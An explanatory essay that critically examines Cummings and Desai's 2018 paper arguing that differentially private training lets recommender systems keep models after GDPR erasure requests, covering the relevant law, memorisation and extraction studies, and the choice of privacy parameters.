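# Rachel Cummings and Deven Desai on differential privacy and GDPR compliance

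## The 2018 paper and its reading of the GDPR

*The Role of Differential Privacy in GDPR Compliance* (2018) is a two-page position paper by Rachel Cummings, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a scholar of law and ethics, both then at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They wrote it for FATREC, a workshop on responsible recommendation in Vancouver, where Yatharth Dubey presented it on 6 October 2018. The paper is about recommender systems, the software that shops and streaming services use to choose what to show each customer, based on the behaviour of all their customers. Cummings and Desai argue that "differentially private learning should be the preferred method" for building such systems in compliance with European data protection law.

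The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a European Union law adopted in 2016 that has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, must have a legal basis for the processing (consent is one of six), tell people about it, and answer their requests to see, correct or erase data about them. Fines for breaching the basic principles or people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation does not apply to anonymous information, from which nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. Its numbered articles are binding. Much of the 2018 paper's argument rests on the recitals printed before them, which explain the articles and guide courts in reading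 them but create no rules of their own.

A firm that receives an erasure request can delete the customer's row from its database, but it may also have to deal with any model it trained on that row. Cummings and Desai point out that many models memorise details of individual training records, so someone might later extract a deleted customer's data from the model. In that case the model itself holds personal data and remains subject to the GDPR. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of a computation. On their account, a model trained under such a limit cannot have memorised anyone, so the firm could delete the row and keep the model as it is.

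Cummings and Desai go further in the slides for the talk than in the paper. On one slide, they describe models learned with differential privacy as "GDPR-compliant aggregate data", whereas in the paper they claim only that compliance is hard to ensure without a formal tool against memorisation. The stronger claim needs an extra premise. A model that has memorised its training data may well fail the legal test, but it does not follow that a model that has memorised nothing passes.

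Both versions also use the word "compliant" in an unusual sense. According to the abstract, most recommender systems are "not sufficiently anonymized to be GDPR compliant". But a firm can lawfully run a model full of personal data if it has a legal basis and meets its other duties under the GDPR, including erasure. Anonymity releases the firm from those duties, which is commercially very valuable, but it is not the same as compliance. The legal argument is better read as being about whether the trained model falls outside the GDPR's scope. Even if it does, the GDPR still applies to the training, because that involved processing personal data.

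### From the right to erasure to the anonymous model

Cummings and Desai start from Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, or right to be forgotten. They quote its opening words, under which a person can have a controller erase personal data "without undue delay", but omit the conditions that follow. The controller must erase the data only if one of six grounds applies, for instance that it no longer needs the data for their original purpose, or that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground for processing remains. The slide's statement that personal data "must be deleted upon user request" is therefore too broad. This probably makes little practical difference for recommender systems, because customers can withdraw consent where the service relies on it. Where recommendations count as direct marketing, customers can also object under Article 21 without giving reasons,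 which triggers erasure.

Cummings and Desai next consider what the firm may keep. Recital 162 concerns processing for "statistical purposes", which covers the collection and processing needed for statistical surveys or for producing statistical results. Firms may later use those results for other purposes, and the recital treats them as aggregate data (data about groups, with no individual records) rather than personal data. Machine learning is a statistical process, so Cummings and Desai ask whether a trained model is such a result. They call this "an open question" and do not answer it.

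There is reason to doubt that recommender systems process data for "statistical purposes" in the sense of Recital 162. Using a statistical method does not make the purpose statistical. A streaming service, for example, fits a model to viewing histories in order to choose films for its customers. A more serious problem is that Recital 162 also requires that the results, and the personal data behind them, are "not used in support of measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person". Cummings and Desai quote this clause but never apply it, although a recommender system uses its model to decide what to show a particular person. The GDPR calls this activity "profiling", which Article 4(4) defines as automated processing to evaluate personal aspects of someone, including their preferences and interests.

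A defender of the paper could reply in two ways, but neither works. The first is to read "decisions" narrowly, as in Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions only where they have legal effects on a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A film suggestion seldom does either. But the drafters left that threshold out of Recital 162, which refers to "measures or decisions" without qualification. The second reply relies on the design that Cummings and Desai propose, in which the firm learns a model from everyone's data under differential privacy and then applies it locally to each user's own data. Only the second stage concerns a particular person, so perhaps the first is pure statistics. But the clause also covers the use of the result, and the second stage uses the model that the first produced.

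Losing Recital 162 costs the firm some privileges. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller may reuse personal data for statistical purposes even if it collected them for something else. Under Article 5(1)(e) it may store personal data for longer if it processes them solely for such purposes. (On the slides, Cummings and Desai attach the longer storage to aggregates. That misplaces the rule: truly anonymous aggregates have no storage limit to extend.)

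The paper does not use a third privilege, in Article 17(3)(d), which bears directly on erasure. It lets a controller refuse to erase data processed for statistical purposes, to the extent that erasure would make those purposes impossible to achieve or seriously impair them. If a recommender system qualified, its operator could argue that retraining the model after every request would have this effect, and could keep the model even if it had memorised people's data and so was not anonymous. But the exception depends on the same doubtful claim to a statistical purpose and on the safeguards of Article 89. Removing one customer out of millions will also rarely make a model less useful, so the operator would have to show that the cost of retraining counts as impairment of the purpose. Article 89(4) suggests a strict reading, because where national law grants further exceptions for statistics and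 the same processing also serves another purpose, those exceptions cover only the statistical part.

None of this defeats the main argument, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, whatever its use. If the model is anonymous, the firm does not need a statistical purpose to keep it. The argument therefore depends on whether the model passes the test for anonymity.

For that test Cummings and Desai turn to Mike Hintze, a privacy lawyer who was formerly Chief Privacy Counsel at Microsoft. Hintze (2018), in *Viewing the GDPR through a De-Identification Lens*, treats de-identification as a spectrum of techniques of different strengths, with different legal duties attached to each. From this article the paper takes three criteria for aggregate data:

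1. Nothing links the data directly to identifying data.
2. There is no "known, systematic way" to identify or re-identify the data.
3. The data do not relate to a specific person.

The criteria come from the levels in Hintze's scheme, which IHE's *De-Identification Handbook*, a guide to health data, borrows and illustrates with patient records. The lowest level is records with names. Next are records under a code name for which the hospital keeps the key, and then records for which no key remains, though each row is still about one patient. Only the top level is anonymous, and IHE notes that Hintze's original version allowed only aggregated data there. Each criterion rules out one of the lower levels. If someone can extract a customer's card number from a model, the model fails the last criterion because the number relates to a specific person. It probably also fails the second if the extraction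 method is repeatable.

Hintze's criteria are a lawyer's commentary, however, and the authoritative wording is in Article 4(1) and Recital 26. Cummings and Desai quote the end of that recital, which excludes anonymous information from the law, but not the middle, which contains the test for identifiability. Under that test, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, "such as singling out" (isolating one person within a dataset), given the cost, the time and the available technology. This is wider than Hintze's second criterion, because an attack can be reasonably likely without being known or systematic. His third criterion is stricter than the law, since the GDPR does not cover information about a specific person if nobody can realistically tell who that person is. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*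 (2026), a draft by the EU's data protection authorities, even aggregate data may still relate to individuals if some technique could reveal information about them.

On one point the recital favours differential privacy more than the paper brings out. The means of identification that count include the controller's own, and a firm that trains a recommender system usually still has the raw data. Many ways of hiding identities fail against an insider with the original records. The guarantee of differential privacy does not depend on what else an attacker knows, as Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024) explain in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*. In principle, it therefore holds against the firm itself as well as outsiders, though how much protection it gives depends on the parameters.

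The GDPR text that Cummings and Desai interpreted in 2018 had not changed by June 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding to Article 4(1), which defines personal data, in response to a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on when pseudonymised data count as personal. A draft circulated among the member states in February 2026 removed the addition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The compromise text of 21 May also omitted it, and the reform was still before the Council of the EU in June, as Truth on the Market reported in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

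### Pseudonymisation as a fallback

Cummings and Desai concede that anonymity "is a high bar to meet", and its exact definition under the GDPR is unsettled. A model that falls short might instead qualify as pseudonymised, an idea for which they thank Hintze in a footnote. Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that it can be attributed to a person only with additional information, which the controller must keep separate and protected. The standard example is a clinical trial in which numbers replace the patients' names and one manager keeps the list that matches them. Article 89 names pseudonymisation as a possible safeguard for statistical processing.

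The fallback does much less than the main argument was meant to do. Recital 26 is explicit that pseudonymised data which someone could attribute to a person with additional information are data about an identifiable person. They remain personal data, and a model that contains them remains under the GDPR. Hintze and El Emam (2018), in *Comparing the benefits of pseudonymisation and anonymisation under the GDPR*, an article that reached its journal the day after the FATREC talk, work through eleven duties and ask which of them survive. They distinguish basic pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers, from a strong form, in which the controller also alters some indirect identifiers (such as age) and destroys the keys. A selection of their results:

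| Duty | Basic pseudonymisation | Strong pseudonymisation | Anonymisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people about the processing | Required | Required | Not required |
| Have a legal basis | Required, with a stronger case for "legitimate interests" | Required, with a much stronger case | Not required |
| Grant access and correction | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Erase on request | Required | May not be required | Not required |
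| Limit how long data are kept | Required | Required | Not required |

Basic pseudonymisation therefore doesn't help a firm that wants to keep its model after an erasure request. Strong pseudonymisation might, because the firm may be unable to tell whose data it should erase. Even then, the firm has to limit how long it keeps the model and still needs a legal basis for using it.

Article 89 is also stricter than the paper suggests. It allows pseudonymisation "provided that those purposes can be fulfilled in that manner", but the next sentence requires a controller to use data that no longer permit identification if it can achieve its statistical purpose that way. Cummings and Desai believe that differential privacy yields anonymous models with little loss of accuracy, so they can hardly recommend pseudonymisation under the same article.

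It is also unclear what pseudonymising a model would mean. The definition fits a table of records with a separate key. A model whose numerical weights encode a customer's details has no such key, and someone who extracts those details may need no additional information to identify the customer. In the slides, Cummings and Desai add to the confusion by writing that the GDPR allows "pseudonymization of aggregate data", since aggregate data in the sense of Recital 162 contain no personal data to pseudonymise. But they are franker there about the technique's weakness. They write that it leaves room for linkage attacks, in which someone matches nameless records against another source that has names, and that one "hopes they don't happen".

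### Data minimisation

The paper never discusses data minimisation by name. This basic principle of the GDPR, set out in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. It applies before any question of anonymity arises, because it governs what data a controller may gather and use. The omission is odd because Article 89(1), which Cummings and Desai cite for pseudonymisation, is largely about data minimisation. Its safeguards for statistical processing are there "in particular in order to ensure respect for the principle of data minimisation", and the next sentence gives pseudonymisation as one way of doing that.

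Differential privacy does not meet this requirement by itself. Suppose a streaming service records what each customer watches, when they pause, and where they are. It trains its recommender system on all of this data and adds random noise during training, which is the usual way to obtain the guarantee. The noise limits what anyone can learn about a customer from the finished model, but the service still holds every record. If a regulator asks why the service needs customers' locations to suggest films, it cannot justify collecting them by pointing to the noise. Under Article 25(2), the duty to process only necessary data covers the amount collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the accessibility of the data, and noise in training affects accessibility at most.

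Differential privacy may even encourage firms to collect more data. The noise it adds reduces accuracy, which a firm can recover by training on more people's data. Nanayakkara and Hullman note that other researchers have proposed the technique as a way to meet the GDPR, but they consider it best suited to cases where someone has to collect and publish the data anyway. The US Census Bureau, their example, has a legal duty to publish statistics and another to keep the answers confidential. They warn policymakers against letting differential privacy justify invasive data gathering where no such duty exists, which is the case for a commercial recommender system.

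If differential privacy adds noise on the customer's own device, before any data reaches the firm, the firm collects less information about each person. The scheme that Cummings and Desai define instead works on a database that the firm already has. Even there, a controller could use differential privacy to support data minimisation by training a model, then keeping the model and deleting the raw records. The reduction in stored data would come from the deletion, which differential privacy does not require.

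## How models retain personal data and what differential privacy guarantees

Cummings and Desai rely on a 2018 experiment on language models and a set of 2011 attacks on recommender systems to argue that trained models retain personal data. Neither study quite establishes this, but later research has made the case much stronger for language models and somewhat stronger for recommender systems.

### Planted secrets in language models

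In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) inserted one sentence, "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, into about five megabytes of news text. They then trained a small neural network on the text to predict the next character. Nothing else in the text could help predict those digits, so if the trained model gave them a higher probability than other digits, it had retained them from that sentence.

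To measure this, they ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them, and computed what they call exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model needs to find the planted number. A number in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, and the top number has about 30. The planted number ranked first in 80% of training runs and in the top ten in the rest. The model was 600 kilobytes when compressed, against 1.7 megabytes for the text, so it was too small to have stored the whole text, yet it kept nine digits that were useless for its task.

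A model that ranks the number first will not necessarily print it readily. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses the exposure measure, stresses that exposure is not a probability of recovery. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search that builds the most probable number digit by digit, and it found the planted number after about 100,000 steps instead of a billion. They also tried it on real emails from the energy company Enron, training a separate model on each sender's mail. They recovered three of the ten credit card and Social Security numbers in six senders' mail. The search requires the model's probabilities and the format of the secret, which a customer of a commercial service may not have.

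Researchers have since tested larger models and looked for personal data that nobody planted. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), the number of real email addresses recovered per run rose from 1 to 263 as the model grew from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the models came from Pythia, an open family of models that differ only in size. *Leak It* (2026) reports extraction rates of 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Removing duplicate documents from the training data made no detectable difference, though with 500 test documents the experiment could have missed a small effect.

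Such figures need a control, because a model can produce a predictable passage without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a passage counts as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher than that of comparable text outside the training data. The control for context in *Leak It* stayed near 6% at every model size, so predictability does not explain why larger models leak more.

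### Leaks through recommendations

Carlini and colleagues tested only models that generate text, which most recommender systems do not do. For recommenders, Cummings and Desai cite *You Might Also Like* (2011), by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues. The paper deals with collaborative filtering, the usual technique, which recommends items based on what other customers chose. Shops often publish part of the result in lists such as "customers who bought this item also bought".

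The attacker starts with a few purchases the target is known to have made, perhaps learned from public reviews, and watches the lists attached to those items. If the same new item climbs in many of those lists at about the same time, the target has probably just bought it. Obscure items give the clearest signal because one purchase changes their lists the most.

On Hunch, a recommendation website, the attack inferred a third of test users' secret answers without error, though only five volunteers took part. On the book site LibraryThing, the attacker could make either 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy or 6 at 90%. Calandrino and colleagues also built a recommendation system much like Amazon's and ran it on film ratings that Netflix had released. The attack recovered 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users, with 90% accuracy.

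They describe a second attack, on systems that find the customers most similar to a given one and recommend what those customers bought. The attacker opens several fake accounts and gives each one about eight purchases the target is known to have made. The system then matches the fake accounts with the target and recommends the target's other purchases to those accounts.

Both attacks infer information from a firm's outputs, either published lists that it keeps updating or recommendations computed from stored records, and not from the weights of a trained model. The study is good evidence that aggregate outputs can reveal information about individuals. The abstract of the 2018 paper says that "most recommender systems" memorise individual entries during training, but the study does not show this, and Cummings and Desai offer no other measurement of it.

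### The definition

Cummings and Desai propose differential privacy as the remedy. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases X and X′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the training procedure. It makes random choices, and Pr is the probability over those choices.
- X and X′ are identical except for one person's data. For questions of erasure, X contains her record and X′ does not.
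- S is any collection of outcomes that someone might worry about, for example all the models from which an attacker could extract her phone number.
- exp(ε) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power ε. It is the factor by which her data can raise the probability of the outcome.
- δ is a small extra allowance on top of that factor.

Suppose a model trained without a woman's record would output her nine-digit number with a probability of one in a billion, the same as a random guess. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, training on her record can raise that probability to at most 2.718 in a billion, which hardly helps an attacker.

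The usual way to train a neural network under this constraint is differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In each step of ordinary training, the software computes how the weights should change to fit each example in a batch. The private version limits the size of each example's contribution, so that no single example can change the weights much. It then adds random noise, similar in size to that limit, to the sum of the contributions. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all steps and gives ε for a chosen δ.

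Differential privacy compares a world with someone's data to a world without it, so it permits anything that can be learned from other people's data. If a service learns that viewers of one crime series usually like another, it can apply that to a viewer whose data it never had. By contrast, the main attack of Calandrino and colleagues fails if the target is not in the database, even if many similar customers are. Differential privacy limits inferences of that kind but still allows ordinary predictions, so a private recommender can still be useful.

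### Who is protected from whom

A recommendation that was differentially private in a customer's own data would be nearly useless to her, because it could hardly depend on what she likes. Cummings and Desai's two-stage design therefore applies differential privacy only to learning the shared model, which is then used locally on each customer's own data without that restriction. The recommendations that all the other users receive are differentially private with respect to her data, while her own can depend on it fully.

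This protects each customer from the other customers, even if they pool everything they see, and from anyone who obtains the shared model. Someone running the fake accounts described above would learn little about her. It doesn't protect her from a flatmate who looks at her recommendations, since those reflect her history, or hide anything from the firm while the firm holds her raw records.

Cummings and Desai describe learning the model once, but a recommender has to be updated for new films and customers. If a firm retrains every week at ε on a database that still includes a given customer, the weekly values add up to 52ε after a year. The main attack in the 2011 study compared successive outputs, so a guarantee for each model alone would not account for it.

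### Does differential privacy "provably prevent" memorisation?

Differential privacy provably limits memorisation, rather than "provably prevents memoization" as Cummings and Desai write, and the limit can be loose. In the nine-digit example, the bound reaches a probability of 1 at an ε of about 20.7, because exp(20.7) is roughly a billion. Above that value, a model that recites the number every time would still satisfy the definition.

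The paper also cites an experiment, and describes it too favourably. According to Cummings and Desai, Carlini and colleagues made a private version of the algorithm that had leaked Social Security numbers, found no leakage, and lost little performance. In fact the private models learned from the news text with one planted number, not from the Enron emails. Carlini and colleagues report these results for them, among others (a lower loss means better predictions):

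| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The model that performed "nearly as well" has an ε of a billion, which guarantees nothing. At an ε of 5.26, the loss is 20% higher than with ordinary training, and at 1.21 it is 36% higher. Still, almost no trace of the planted number was found in any private model, including the two in the table whose ε is too large to guarantee its protection. Carlini and colleagues explain in a later version of the paper that the calculated ε is only an upper limit and that measured leakage is often far below it. A firm could take some comfort from that, but it would be relying on a test of one attack against one number rather than a proof.

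The limit also loosens when several people's records contain the same fact. Removing k people from the database one at a time applies the factor exp(ε) k times, so the bound for a group of k people is exp(kε) when δ = 0; when δ is above zero, that term grows too. If ε is again 1 and five members of a household have all given the firm the same nine-digit number, the bound on the probability of that number appearing rises from 2.7 to about 148 in a billion. With 21 people, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability. An address that appears in the records of a whole circle of friends may therefore lack the strong protection given to a secret that only one person told the firm.

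The same arithmetic applies to one person with many records. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, note that the guarantee depends on whether its unit is a single record or all of an individual's data. Cummings and Desai define neighbouring databases by whole users, which is the right choice for erasure. If they had defined them by single viewings, the bound for a customer with 200 viewings would be 200ε.

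Cummings and Desai quote Carlini and colleagues' finding that unintended memorisation "is not due to over-fitting", then argue that differential privacy prevents memorisation because it keeps an algorithm from "overfitting to individual entries". These claims are compatible because they use "overfitting" in different senses. Carlini and colleagues mean that a model has trained for so long that its predictions on new text get worse. In their experiments, exposure peaked when those predictions were at their best, and standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), had no effect on it. Cummings and Desai mean that the model depends too much on single records.

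That reading removes the contradiction, but the theorem on their slides does not rule out memorisation of a single line. Under the theorem, an ε-differentially private algorithm cannot overfit its training set by more than ε. Overfitting here means the average difference between performance on training data and on new data, and one memorised line among millions barely changes that average. The guarantee follows directly from the definition of differential privacy instead. If S is the set of all models from which an attacker can extract a given number, the definition bounds the probability that training produces a model in S, whatever the model's average performance.

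### Language models trained with differential privacy

In 2018 the only differentially private language models in this debate were tiny. Google has since trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, under differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ of about one in ten billion. To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation.

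This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For a nine-digit number that occurs in one sequence, the bound is about 7.5 in a billion. If the document containing the number was included seven times, the bound rises to about one in 800, and for a number in eleven different sequences the guarantee gives no bound. These are worst cases, and the extraction test suggests that real leakage is far lower, though the test did not target heavily repeated text. Still, VaultGemma correctly answers some trivia questions, presumably because the answers occur in many sequences. The model could retain a personal detail that occurred as often in the same way.

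Differential privacy lowers accuracy substantially. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scores 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible ending of a story, the scores are 39.1% and 61.0%. The two models also differ in design and training data, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. The VaultGemma team estimates that private training is about five years behind ordinary training.

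Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models state falsehoods in place of facts they failed to learn, rather than just leaving those facts out. When asked to write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics, the private model VaultGemma got 39.5% of its factual claims right, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. A GPT-2 model from 2019, which had not been trained on the articles, got 39.1% right.

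In another experiment, they taught a small GPT-2 model invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ordinary training, the model needed to see a fact once in each of 15 passes through the data to learn it. With differential privacy at an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even when they occurred 60 times per pass. So repeated facts are much safer in practice than the group bound suggests, at least in a small model, but the noise that protects them also keeps the model from learning harmless facts.

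*LLM-CEG* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Models fine-tuned on clinical text with differential privacy predicted general English better than the model fine-tuned without it. The ordinary model had fitted the clinical text too closely, which the noise apparently prevented. But the test used 50 sentences with no clinical content, and Ramesh and colleagues show that a model can predict text better and still get more facts wrong.

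None of this settles how much accuracy a recommender would lose. A recommender has to learn broad patterns of taste and can do without rare facts, so it may lose less than a language model. Cummings and Desai's optimism about accuracy could well be right for their own case, but the experiment they cite does not support it. If a firm builds its recommender on an existing language model, private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. As the VaultGemma team warns, the underlying model still retains whatever it memorised earlier.

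### What it offers when someone asks for erasure

Suppose a customer asks for erasure after training. The firm deletes her row from the database X, leaving the database called X′ in the definition. Any given model was about as likely to result from training on X′ as from training on X. Retraining could produce a different model, because training is random, but the existing model gives little indication of whether her record was ever there. On this basis, the paper claims that the firm may keep the model.

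Unlike testing, the differential privacy bound covers each person in the training data from the start. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model before release, finds no significant leakage on average, and later receives an erasure request. That average is weak evidence about the person making the request, and once the company has deleted the training data, it can no longer compare models trained with and without that person's data. A guarantee proved in advance avoids both problems if the company chose ε sensibly and implemented the training correctly.

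If a thousand customers ask for erasure, the bound for each is still ε when the model is compared with one trained on everyone's data but hers. If the firm must instead show that the model looks as though none of the thousand had ever been customers, the bound rises to 1,000ε, which is too weak to be useful at any usual value of ε. The right to erasure belongs to individuals, which favours comparing one person at a time. This comparison works less well when the people who leave share the sensitive fact, as a family might.

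Cryptographers Sanjam Garg, Shafi Goldwasser and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan tried to define deletion precisely in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). They compare the real world with an imaginary one in which the person never handed over any data. After deletion, the firm's stored state and everything others have seen should look nearly the same in both worlds. A differentially private model that the firm leaves unchanged may not meet this standard. At ε = 1, an observer could correctly identify which world they were in up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

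Aloni Cohen, Adam Smith, Marika Swanberg and Vasudevan (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this standard requires secrecy even before deletion. A social network could not meet it, because its members post things so that others will see them. They propose "deletion-as-control", under which a firm may use the data freely until the request and is restricted only in what it keeps and does afterwards. They prove that a firm can meet deletion-as-control by publishing a series of updated models under differential privacy, and that accuracy does not depend on how many people have asked for deletion. The result suits a recommender, but it needs one guarantee for the whole series of models, which the 2018 design does not provide.

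## How strong the guarantee must be: choosing epsilon and delta

A firm can call its model differentially private at any ε and δ, so the label means little without their values. Cummings and Desai call choosing these parameters a major challenge for policy. They report that the preferred ε in much of the theoretical literature is below one or shrinks as the database grows, for instance in proportion to 1/√n for n people, which would be about 0.001 for a million customers. Practitioners prefer larger values because they give more accurate results. On their last slide, Cummings and Desai compare an example ε of 0.01 from theory with 42 at Apple and about 9 at the US Census Bureau.

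The theoretical side of this comparison is sound, but the figures for practice need more care. Francis, in *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, describes general agreement among theorists that an ε below 0.1 is very safe and one below 1 is probably acceptable.

### The figures for Apple and the Census

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy when collecting data on how people use their devices, but it did not publish its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, determined it by reverse-engineering the software. Each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, close to what theorists recommend. But a device could send several items a day, and their privacy losses add up. For the four uses Apple first announced, the software allowed a total ε of 16 per day: 10 for links into apps,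 4 for new words, and 1 each for emojis and search hints. The links did not yet work on Macs, so the actual limit there was 6. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1 it was 14.

The number 42 does not appear in their paper. They found that the daily limit had risen by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11, which would bring it to 43. Wired reported 43 in *How One of Apple's Key Privacy Safeguards Falls Short* (2017), and the 42 on the slide is probably a mistake for 43. If so, the figure applies to software that Apple could still have changed before release.

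The slide also omits that these limits are per day. Apple renews the allowance daily and carries over any unused part, so an iPhone user at an ε of 14 a day could reach 420 in a month. According to Wired, Google's comparable system for Chrome has an ε of 2 per item and a ceiling of 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime.

Apple disputed the totals, telling Wired that adding the values together makes no sense because it does not link different kinds of data or build profiles of individuals over time. Korolova replied that differential privacy means assuming the worst of the company, and that Apple could drop its other safeguards without anyone noticing. She is right about the guarantee. Apple may be right that the actual risk was lower, but its customers would have to trust the company on that. Researchers at Imperial College London later found that Apple's scheme left people open to attacks that could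 reveal the skin tone of the emojis they use or the political leaning of the news sites they visit (*Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*).

Cummings and Desai give no source for the Census figure. The 2020 census, the bureau's best-known use of differential privacy, took place after the talk, so the figure presumably refers to an earlier product or a plan.

### What the numbers permit

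When δ = 0, ε limits how far an output can shift anyone's beliefs about whether a given person is in the data:

odds after seeing the output ≤ exp(ε) × odds before

This follows from the definition by Bayes' rule. An observer who starts with even odds can reach at most 2.718 to 1 at ε = 1, a probability of 73%. At ε = 9 the limit is about 8,103 to 1, or 99.99%. The table also includes an observer who starts at 1%, and one guessing the nine-digit number from the earlier example, who starts at one in a billion.

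| ε | exp(ε) | Limit for an observer who starts at 50% | Limit for an observer who starts at 1% | Limit for the nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 9 | 8,103 | 99.99% | 98.8% | 8 in a million |
| 14 | 1.2 million | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.2 in a thousand |
| 42 | 1.7 billion billion | effectively none | effectively none | none |

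At ε = 9, an observer may become almost certain that someone is in the data, yet still have less than one chance in 100,000 of getting her nine-digit number. The number is safer only because it was so hard to guess to begin with. In *Attaxonomy*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) set out the general theorem that an attacker who uses the output to reconstruct a person's record succeeds at most exp(ε) times as often as one who guesses without it. A random guess at a four-digit PIN has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, so at ε = 9 the upper limit on the attacker's chance is 81%. Most secrets in a recommender's data are easier to guess than a PIN. For example, there are only two possible answers to whether a customer has watched a film about a particular illness.

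Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, gave Wired a similar example. Someone tells a health app about a one-in-a-million condition, and the phone reports it to the company each day at ε = 14. McSherry said the company's analysts could be about 50% sure that the person has the condition after one report, and virtually certain after two. The formula gives 55% after one report and more than 99.999% after two.

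A firm can also start from the risk it would accept and calculate the ε it needs. If an observer's probability estimate starts at 1% and should never rise above 5%, ε can be at most 1.65. This is difficult to apply because observers start with different estimates depending on what they know, and a customer's sister knows more than a stranger does.

### Why a large ε can still stop attacks

These limits are worst cases, and how close an attacker can get to them depends on where the noise is added. Apple adds it on each person's device. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the device reports a yes-or-no answer but flips it with probability 1/(exp(ε) + 1), a formula that Tang and colleagues also observed in Apple's software. The device flips 27% of answers at ε = 1 but only about one in 8,100 at ε = 9, where the company receives almost the raw data and can actually reach the 99.99% in the table.

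A recommender trained as Cummings and Desai propose gives better protection in practice at the same ε. Training adds noise to a sum of many people's contributions, and outsiders see at most the finished model. The standard calculation of ε, however, assumes an attacker who watches every training step and knows everyone else's data. Cummings and colleagues consider such an attacker "far too strong" in many settings to guide the choice of parameters. The gap between this attacker and a real outsider helps explain why Carlini and colleagues found almost no trace of their planted number even in a model with an ε of a billion.

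Such results cover only attacks already tried, so at ε = 9 a firm has to argue that nobody will find a much better one. The EDPB's draft guidelines warn that re-identification typically becomes more likely over time, as techniques improve and additional information becomes available. If the likelihood is no longer insignificant, anonymous data become personal data again. A firm that relies on tests would therefore have to keep repeating them.

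### Delta and the deleted key

Cummings and Desai describe δ as the maximum probability that the ε guarantee fails. Allowing a small δ is worthwhile when a computation has many steps, as training does. With δ = 0, the values of ε for the steps simply add up. With a positive δ, a standard theorem gives a total for k steps of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(exp(ε) − 1)

which grows roughly with the square root of k when ε is small. A thousand steps at ε = 0.01 add up to 10 by simple addition, but to only about 2.1 if the firm accepts a δ of one in a billion.

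The paper recommends a "cryptographically small" δ, which it defines as one that shrinks faster than exp(−n) for a database of n people. Cummings and Desai cannot have intended this. For a million customers, exp(−n) is a decimal point followed by more than 434,000 zeros. With a δ that small, the formula saves nothing unless training has more than twice as many steps as there are customers. They probably meant something like the chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key in one try, about 3 in 10³⁹, and their legal argument makes sense on that reading.

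Cummings and Desai compare anonymisation with a practical method of erasure, in which a firm encrypts a customer's data and deletes the key instead of wiping every copy. The encrypted data still exist, and someone might guess the key, but the chance is negligible. They reason that if the GDPR allows that chance when a firm erases data, it may also allow an equally small δ when a firm anonymises data.

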